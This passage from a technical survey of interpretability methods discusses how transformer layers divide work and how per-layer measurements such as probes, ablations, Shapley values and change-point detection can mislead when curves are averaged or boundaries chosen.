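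This division between layers developed during training. Early on, when the network relied only on the last few tokens, the probe for the missing token stopped improving after the first few layers. The architecture was the same throughout training, so it doesn't alone determine which layers contribute.

The steps of a task don't always require separate layers, although the levels of a grammar can. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on puzzles in which potions move a stone between the corners of a cube. Given examples of every one-potion move, the model learned to predict the result of five potions almost perfectly, with no more training than it needed for two. Four layers were enough for five moves because the end point depends only on the last potion used along each of the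 cube's three directions, and a network can work these out in parallel instead of following the path.

The model also learned in stages. It first restricted its answers to the eight stones in the puzzle, then to those within reach, and then to the right one. These stages of training needn't correspond to successive layers.

### Messages up and down a hierarchy

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar grammar to explain why a sentence and its translation have similar representations in a model's middle layers. Its two artificial languages share upper-level rules but have different lower-level rules and different tokens. In the main experiments, every symbol produces exactly two others, so the shape of the tree is known.

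The best way to predict the next token in such a language is belief propagation, which passes messages along the branches of the tree. A message is a list with one number for each possible symbol at a given place. Upward messages collect evidence from the tokens already seen. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the messages from a symbol's two children, the message for the parent is

$$u(b) = \sum_{a_1, a_2} \psi(b; a_1, a_2)\, u_1(a_1)\, u_2(a_2),$$

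where $\psi$ is 1 if the grammar lets $b$ produce $a_1$ and $a_2$, and 0 otherwise. Downward messages carry the combined evidence towards the missing token. If that token is the second child, its message is

$$d(a_2) = \sum_{b, a_1} d(b)\, \psi(b; a_1, a_2)\, u_1(a_1).$$

For example, suppose the first two tokens of a four-token sentence identify their parent as X, and X is followed by Y or Z with equal probability. Y produces "c d" and Z produces "g e". The downward message first assigns Y and Z a probability of 0.5 each. The third token is "c", which rules out Z, so the message for the fourth token assigns probability 1 to "d".

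A tree with $L$ levels of rules requires $L - 1$ upward steps and $L$ downward steps, or $2L - 1$ in total, so a tree with four levels requires seven. If each layer performs one step, the middle layers contain the high-level symbols that the two languages share, while the layers at both ends deal with symbols specific to one language.

Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on these languages and measured similarity by the ranks of nearest neighbours, as Cheng and colleagues did between layers. Translated sentences were most similar in the middle layers. The researchers also built theoretical networks whose layers contain the messages of each step, and similarity varied across their layers in much the same way. In these networks, messages that are no longer needed fade by half at each step. The researchers chose this rate because it matched the trained transformers best, though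 other rates gave the same general shape.

When Doshi and colleagues trained deeper transformers on the same data, the profile stretched over all the layers. Csordás and colleagues inferred similar stretching from linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model, but they couldn't know how many steps the models needed. The algorithm in Doshi's experiment has only seven steps, so the extra layers must be dividing up work that fewer layers could do. This fits the idea that training favours small refinements, but none of these experiments establishes why training spreads the work out. The tendency isn't universal, since Parley's networks made their early, local predictions in the first few layers.

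The training data can also change which algorithm a network learns. When the tree's shape is fixed, a shortcut with $L + 1$ steps combines all the downward steps into one final update. Transformers trained only on unmixed sentences behaved as if they used this shortcut, in which case their representations of translations should be most similar just before the last layer. When each eligible part of a training sentence had a 10% chance of appearing in the other language, transformers consistently showed the full sequence of upward and downward steps, with the greatest similarity in the middle.

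The two groups of transformers had the same architecture, so the training data alone must have moved the most abstract features. This is stronger evidence than Parley's comparison between fixed and varying shapes, which used networks of different depths. It also helps separate the first two causes. The network has to return to language-specific features at some point because its output is a token in a particular language. The number of layers this takes depends on the steps needed.

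### Do stages recur in every loop?

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times. If a layer's role depended on its position in the whole computation, the first loop would carry out the early stages and the last loop the late ones. If each layer had a fixed role, every loop would go through all the stages.

Blayney and colleagues compared these possibilities by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention. If $H_i$ is the entropy of the attention weights at position $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, a head's mixing score is

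$$\frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{H_i}{\ln i}.$$

The score is 0 if every position attends to a single token and 1 if every position attends equally to all the tokens available to it. They then calculated how closely the profile within one loop matched that of a whole ordinary model.

| Looped model | How it was trained | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | loops added to a pretrained model | 0.89 |
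| Parcae 770M | looped from the start | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | looped from the start | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | looped from the start | −0.24 |

In three of the four models, each loop goes through something like the full sequence of stages. Llama's result is the least surprising because its layers had already specialised before anyone looped them. The profiles for Llama, Parcae and Huginn include separate layers that run only once, before or after the loops, and these layers contribute to the correlations.

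The repetition is partly a consequence of the design. In every model but Ouro, the states settled into a cycle, so a given layer received nearly the same input in each loop and, because its weights were also the same, had to produce nearly the same attention pattern. The more informative result is that a whole sequence of stages fits within one loop. This also happened in small models that Blayney and colleagues trained from scratch with four loops, even though training scored only the final output.

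A larger version of Ouro is further evidence against a fixed link between role and depth. Its developers made a 48-layer block by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller model. Each half has a profile like that of an ordinary Llama model, so the stages occur twice in every loop. But a layer's weights don't completely determine its role, because when Blayney and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro for more loops than in training, its states kept drifting and the stages changed.

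Ouro also shows the effect of having tokens at both ends. It has no separate layers before or after the loops, so the same block has to read the input and prepare the output. In later loops, the logit lens's accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls in the block's first layers and rises again towards its end. The early layers seem to move the state out of the coordinates used for output, and the later ones seem to move it back. In the other models, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the separate final layers, which run only once. Output-related features therefore appear wherever a model has to produce an output, which is good evidence for the first cause.

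The evidence that loops gradually refine an answer is mixed. In Huginn, probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions improved greatly over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off, so repeating the same layers can improve a representation. But next-token predictions in the models tested did not become meaningfully more certain from one loop to the next.

### Normalisation and wasted depth

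Most current language models normalise only the input to each sublayer (pre-norm), so the residual stream itself can keep growing. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers. After four layers, the next addition is half as long as the stream, but after 100 layers it is only a tenth as long.

Even without training, the residual stream can grow so large that a block hardly changes its direction. Blayney and colleagues saw this when they looped randomly initialised pre-norm models without feeding the original input back in. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes how the mean and variance of the states grow across layers under pre-norm, which can make very deep models unstable to train.

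In 2025 Sun, Song and colleagues named the weakness of late layers "the curse of depth". According to *IMU-1* (2026), they attribute it to the accumulated effects of normalisation. Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$:

$$\text{LN}_l(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)$$

At layer 100 the factor is 0.1. This directly shrinks the input to late layers, which should limit how much they add to the stream. *IMU-1* adopts the method to give deeper layers a proportional share of the influence on the output.

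*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested several kinds of normalisation in models with up to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling made the loss worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-norm improved up to 256 layers but was worse at 512. The paper's own method, which widens the stream instead of damping it, improved almost all the way to 512 layers and had the lowest loss. LayerNorm Scaling still broke down when the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth. Pre-norm's decline at 512 layers is less certain because it comes from one run at a learning rate shared by all the methods.

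Normalisation clearly affects how useful extra layers are. But if pre-norm models can still benefit from added depth up to 256 layers, growth of the residual stream doesn't make the late layers useless in ordinary models, most of which have fewer than 128 layers. Gradual growth also can't explain the sudden drop in layers' contributions that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle of the network.

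Normalisation can also influence what layers do, at least in their attention. Huginn, the one looped model without the familiar stages, normalises its stream at every layer, which prevents massive activations. To test whether their absence matters, Blayney and colleagues removed massive activations from the retrofitted Llama by setting the output of one early MLP to zero. The Llama's mixing profile then no longer resembled that of an ordinary model. So massive activations seem necessary for these attention stages, but this result doesn't explain why abstract features appear in the middle or token features at the ends.

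### How far a grammar resembles natural text

Both grammars are much simpler than natural language. They have 8 or 16 symbols per level, and every sentence has the same number of levels. All rules of the same kind are equally likely. Predicting the next word of a real text may also require facts about the world, the topic of an earlier paragraph or the writer's intentions, none of which the grammars include. Parley acknowledges that inside-outside computation can't account for all of language processing.

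Parley's grammar produces many short stretches with two possible analyses, but almost no complete sentences with two, like "I saw him with the binoculars", where either person could have the binoculars. Its transformers can therefore nearly always find a single correct structure once they have enough context. A language model often has to continue a text without being able to settle on one structure, and may need to keep several interpretations active until late in the network.

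Doshi and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory on real language. They fitted a linear map from each layer's state to the next layer's, then subtracted the map's prediction from the actual next state. The remainder, which they call layerwise novelty, is meant to isolate what a layer produces from what was already present in the stream. The theory predicts that novelty should be more similar between translations than the full states are, because it leaves out most of the language-specific information from earlier layers.

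This was true at most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, on English sentences from the European Parliament paired with Polish or Romanian translations. Novelty also worked better than subtracting the previous state. The result supports the idea that middle layers add content shared between languages to a stream that still carries the original words. However, any theory in which middle layers do this would predict the same result, whether or not the model uses belief propagation.

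## Combining per-layer measurements

Most methods described so far produce a curve with one value per layer. To describe a whole network, or language models in general, researchers line up curves from different models, average them and divide them into stages. Each step can hide a real difference or create a pattern that no model has.

### Lining up curves from different models

Researchers define relative depth in slightly different ways. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) divides each layer's index by the largest index. It then interpolates every curve onto 50 evenly spaced depths, averages the curves, and shows the standard error across models. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) numbers layers from 0 and divides each layer's index by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, the sixth layer is at 6/12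 = 0.5 by the first definition and 5/11 ≈ 0.45 by the second.

A bigger problem is that extra layers may not lengthen every part of a model in proportion. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) used tuned lenses to divide the layers of eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models into three phases. For every ten extra layers in a Qwen model, the first phase grew by about one layer and the middle phase by about nine, while the last phase didn't grow at all.

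Suppose a 20-layer model and a 60-layer model both change abruptly after layer 4. The change is at a relative depth of 0.2 in the first and 0.07 in the second, so the averaged curve rises in two steps although each model has only one. Plotting the curves by the number of layers from the start, and again from the end, would reveal this. Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth matched best in two Qwen models. Some changes can still happen at a fixed number of layers from the start or end, because stretching the whole network and stretching only its middle give similar positions for most layers.

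The best depth for a probe can also depend on which tokens it reads. *STONIC* (2026) probed models for the values they express. For one measure, the median best relative depth was 0.94 when the probes read the end of the prompt. It was 0 when they read an average over the tokens of the model's decision, probably because those tokens already state the decision. *STONIC* warns against assuming that layers at the same relative depth correspond across architectures.

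### Rescaling and error bars

Researchers often rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. A probe whose accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.52 then looks the same as one whose accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Averaging across models can also make a pattern from one model family look general. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many dimensions the states fill in eight models. In all eight, the measurement had a low point in the middle layers and rose at the end, but only the Qwen models had a peak in the early layers. An average over all eight would show a smaller early peak, even though the Llama and Mistral models have no early peak.

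The states themselves can also be rescaled. Eliasof measured the effective rank of the token states in multiple-choice prompts, after subtracting their mean. Across 14 models, the lowest value was away from both ends of the network in 99.97% of 19,880 prompt-model combinations, and still in 91.3% after Eliasof rescaled every centred state to the same length. The low point in the middle therefore doesn't come only from a few very long states. But each curve had only five points, so values in random order would have their minimum away from the ends 60% of the time.

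Error bars depend on what the researchers resample. A standard error across models measures uncertainty about the average model but gives little information about how prompts differ. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) resamples the stimuli to give each layer a 95% interval. Such intervals don't directly show how certain a peak's position is. To measure that, researchers have to find the peak again in each resample, as Kumar did for deception probes.

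### A plateau that no token has

Suppose a feature switches from 0 to 1 at layer 8 for half the tokens and at layer 16 for the other half.

| Layers | Tokens that switch at layer 8 | Tokens that switch at layer 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 onwards | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each token has only two stages, but the average across tokens has three, with a plateau in the middle. The average would be the same if every token stayed at 0.5 from layer 8 to layer 15, but the standard deviation across tokens in those layers would then be 0 instead of 0.5.

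*MENTIS* (2026) probably contains a real example. It looked for the layer where a measure of the changes caused by alignment training peaked. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the mean peak was at layer 20.3, with a standard deviation of 13.4 across prompts. A spread that large requires more than half the prompts to have peaked within four layers of one end of the network or the other, so layer 20 describes most prompts poorly. In OLMo 2 7B, the mean was 29.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average is informative there.

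### Correlated layers and change points

Neighbouring layers have similar states, so their measurement errors tend to be in the same direction. If the correlation between errors is 0.9 for adjacent layers and falls geometrically with distance, averaging over 32 layers is only about as precise as averaging two or three independent measurements.

For the same reason, success at many layers doesn't count as repeated confirmation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that lead a 70-billion-parameter model to respond in an unusual way. At every layer from 4 onwards, these probes beat probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe on a small model that never gave such responses was a more informative control. That probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 at layers 36 to 76 of the large model, so much of the signal was available from the prompt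 alone.

Change-point detection looks for boundaries in a curve. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which applies it to training checkpoints, describes the general method. It divides the values $y$ into segments at breakpoints $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} C(y_{\tau_k : \tau_{k+1}}) + \beta K,$$

where $C$ measures how badly a simple model fits a segment and $\beta$ is the price of each extra breakpoint.

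The method can find stages in a curve that has none. Suppose eight layers have the values 1 to 8, and let $C$ be the sum of squared distances from a segment's average. $C$ is 42 for a single segment, while two segments of four layers have a $C$ of 5 each, or 10 in total. With $\beta = 10$, the best solution has one breakpoint, in the middle of a steady rise. Fitting a straight line to each segment would require no breakpoint.

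Lombardo and colleagues used a method that fixes the number of stages in advance. They took the directions that each layer's tuned lens corrects most strongly and measured how similar these were between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, levelled off and fell. They then drew a straight line between the ends of each half of the curve and placed a boundary where the curve was furthest from the line. This always gives one boundary in each half, and therefore three stages. Curves with a single hump fitted the data well, but a smooth hump needn't have sharp boundaries.

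Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, used two different rules. To find the end of the first stage, they measured the similarity $g^k$ between the states for a question and its translation at layer $k$, and looked for the first change of sign in

$$g^{k+1} - 2g^k + g^{k-1},$$

which is positive where the curve bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the similarities from layer 0 onwards begin 0.582, 0.640, 0.745, 0.772. The expression is 0.047 at layer 1 and −0.078 at layer 2, so the boundary is at layer 2. But the similarity keeps rising, to 0.851 at layer 12, and the sign changes again at layer 4.

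Shao and colleagues started the last stage at layer 30, using a cut-off of 0.94 on the similarity between neighbouring layers. But the similarity between languages started to fall at layer 24 and was down to 0.515 by layer 30. Using the similarity between languages for this boundary too would start the last stage about six layers earlier.

Measuring only some layers limits how precisely any boundary can be located. In a larger test, Eliasof sampled nine depths, spaced 0.125 of the network's depth apart, or about four layers in a 32-layer model. The 95% intervals for the position of the minimum were narrower than 0.05, but they only show that the minimum fell at the same sampled depth almost every time. When Eliasof measured every layer, the minimum stayed at the same layer when the prompt wording and answer order changed.

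### Where the studies put their boundaries

The table lists the main proposed boundaries by relative depth. An asterisk marks a position that depends heavily on a cut-off, an assumed number of stages or a readout in the output's coordinates.

| Study | Model | Statistic | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | deletions, logit lens, neuron counts | first few layers | 0.5* | last few layers |
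| Csordás and colleagues | mainly Llama 3.1 70B | layer contributions and skipping | – | 0.5 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | four 32-layer models | intrinsic dimension | 0.19–0.22 | 0.63 | – |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | six models | massive activations, attention | 0.20 | – | 0.85 |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-2 | rank of linear maps | 0.25* | – | 0.83* |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 | tuned-lens directions | 0.20* | – | 0.79* |
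| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude | Jacobian lens | 0.38 | – | 0.92* |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | similarity between languages and layers | 0.06* | 0.63–0.69* | 0.94* |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen 2 7B Instruct | similarity between languages and layers | 0.11* | – | 0.93* |
| Parley | small models of a grammar | probes for hidden symbols | – | 0.5 | – |

Four studies place an early boundary between 0.19 and 0.25, but they may not have found the same event. Three statistics give different early boundaries in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation appears at the first layer, the similarity between languages first bends downwards at layer 2 of the instruction-tuned version, and the peak in intrinsic dimension starts at layer 6 or 7. The average of 0.20 in Lombardo and colleagues' study also depends on how deep their models were, because the first phase has a nearly fixed number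 of layers.

The agreement on the midpoint is more convincing. Lad and colleagues' boundary depends on readouts in the output's coordinates, but Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping tests point to a similar depth. Parley's midpoint is weaker evidence, because the best algorithm for that grammar has an upward and a downward pass.

Most of the late boundaries come from measurements that involve the output's coordinates. A tuned lens has less to correct as it approaches the output, and a Jacobian lens approaches the identity matrix, so both must change near the end regardless of what the layers do. Deletions give some independent evidence of a late boundary, but only in some models.

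Some boundaries are assumptions. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) defines the middle of the network in advance as depths 0.35 to 0.70. It finds that states in the final layer are arranged more like a tree than those in the middle, but this comparison can't establish where the middle begins. Other boundaries may not exist in every architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds a milder compression valley in transformers with gated attention or with connections that reuse early signals.

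Shao and colleagues also tested their stages by reducing the numerical precision of one stage at a time. In Llama, accuracy on the LogicalDeduction dataset was 43.2% when the active reasoning stage ran at low precision and 47.5% to 48.9% when one of the other stages did. But the active reasoning stage has 20 layers on this dataset, while the first and last stages have two each, so its size could explain much of the difference.

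### When the effects of layers don't add up

Suppose layers 1 and 2 can each write the same feature, and the model needs at least one copy of it. Deleting either layer alone changes nothing, but deleting both removes the feature. A researcher who deleted only one layer at a time would conclude that neither layer matters.

Pairwise ablation deletes the two layers separately and together. If $v(S)$ is the model's performance when only the layers in $S$ are present, the interaction between layers 1 and 2 is

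$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

Here the performance is 1 with either or both layers and 0 with neither, so $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. A negative interaction means the layers can replace each other, while a positive one means they depend on each other.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead gives each layer a share of the total. It adds the layers one at a time in every possible order and averages the improvement each layer brings. For layer $l$ of $L$, this is

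$$\phi_l = \sum_{S \subseteq T \setminus \{l\}} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{l\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $T$ is the set of all layers. In the example, whichever layer comes first brings an improvement of 1 and the other brings 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) lists the axioms that Shapley values satisfy. Two of them determine this answer directly, because interchangeable layers must get equal shares and the shares must add up to the total.

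| Case | Loss without layer 1 | Loss without layer 2 | Loss without both | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Each layer adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both layers are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Shapley values therefore recover the contribution that single deletions miss, but they are the same in all three cases, whereas the interaction differs between them. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes extensions of the Shapley value to pairs and larger groups, and *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) explains such interactions as a measure of nonlinearity. Both papers apply these interactions to a model's inputs, but the same calculation works for layers.

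Testing every pair of layers in a 32-layer model takes 496 double deletions. Exact Shapley values would require all $2^{32}$ subsets of layers, about 4.3 billion, as *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore test only a sample of the subsets. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) removed at most four neighbouring layers at a time, assuming that distant layers interact weakly. This shortcut would miss the strong links that Csordás and colleagues found between some distant layers. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) shrinks layers instead of deleting them and restores them in random orders, so it measures each layer with many combinations of the others degraded.

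None of these methods removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Once many layers are missing, the model's predictions may be no better than guesses, and adding one layer back makes little difference, however useful that layer is in the intact model. Pairwise tests can also miss backups that involve three layers and self-repair by components outside the pair.

### Pooling layers

Researchers can detect a feature without knowing where the model produces it, so they can combine several layers. Tenney and colleagues did this for BERT with a weighted sum, but the weights are an unreliable measure of each layer's importance. If two layers have identical states, the probe can divide their weight between them in any way without changing the sum. A layer whose state vectors are ten times as long also contributes ten times as much for the same weight, unless the researchers rescale the states first.

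A multi-layer probe can instead receive all the states side by side, which gives it more information but also more ways to overfit. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) found that its multi-layer probe beat the best single layer by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points in every model tested. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes on all layers did about as well on a monitoring task as linear probes on one layer at a depth of 0.8. With small nonlinear probes, the single layer did better on both datasets.

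Shi and colleagues' routed sparse autoencoder chooses one layer for each token. It adds up the states $x_i$ from the middle half of the network, and a small router turns the sum into a probability for each layer:

$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W_{\text{router}} \sum_i x_i\Big)$$

The method takes the state from the layer with the highest probability, multiplies it by that probability, and passes it to a dictionary shared by all layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 64 active latents, Shi and colleagues found 22.5% more interpretable features and a 22.3% higher interpretation score than with ordinary dictionaries.

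The ordinary dictionaries all came from layer 11, about three-quarters of the way through the network, so the comparison isn't with the best single layer. Choosing layers at random sometimes produced more features than the trained router, although the number fell faster as more latents were active. Much of the gain in features may therefore come from using several layers. The router's choice of layer also doesn't identify where the model produces a feature, because training only rewards choices that make the state easy to reconstruct.

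### Choosing one layer

Picking the highest-scoring of many layers exaggerates that layer's accuracy. If 32 probes all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best will score about 0.82 on average. This bias grows with the number of layers tested. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) at first probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances at a high score. It then switched to 12 evenly spaced layers per model and chose the layer on different data from those used to score it. The remaining bias from picking the best layer was 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

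A probe at a fixed layer is often nearly as good as one at the best layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose the best layer on one set of held-out data and scored it on another. The layer used throughout the paper scored within 0.006 AUROC of the best for every concept in every model. For truthfulness in Qwen, for example, the fixed layer scored 0.961 and the best layer scored 0.967. The steering experiments always used the same layer as the probe, so they don't show whether the best layer for reading a feature is also the best for changing it.

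When the curve has a plateau, any layer well inside it is a reasonable choice. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trained probes with five random seeds at every layer of a robot-control model. The paper chose layer 10 because scores there were close to their maximum and the layer was far from the drops at both ends of the curve.

Results can also depend on where within a layer the measurement is taken. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared the residual stream with other points inside each layer. Choosing the best layer usually helped more than choosing the best point within a layer, and choosing both helped most. With a fixed rule of reading the output of the second normalisation step 60% of the way through the network, Gemma 3 4B matched the specialised embedding model GritLM-7B without any finetuning of Gemma.

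### A procedure for surveying layers

1. Decide whether the survey measures presence, production or use. For presence, train probes or dictionaries on the residual stream and add controls. For production, measure what each layer adds, and copy or remove only that addition. For use, change the feature in a layer's input and measure how the layer's output changes.
2. Record every layer if possible. State which token positions the survey covers, where the layer numbers start, and whether the last state comes before or after the final normalisation.
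3. Plot curves for individual prompts or tokens before averaging them. Plot models separately too, by relative depth and by the number of layers from each end.
4. Resample whole prompts to find the uncertainty in a peak or boundary. Report a range of layers, and score any chosen layer on new data.
5. Compare a model with stages to one in which the curve changes gradually. Check the boundaries with a statistic that doesn't depend on the same lens, cut-off or very long states.
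6. If the survey deletes layers, delete some pairs and larger groups as well, including layers that are far apart.
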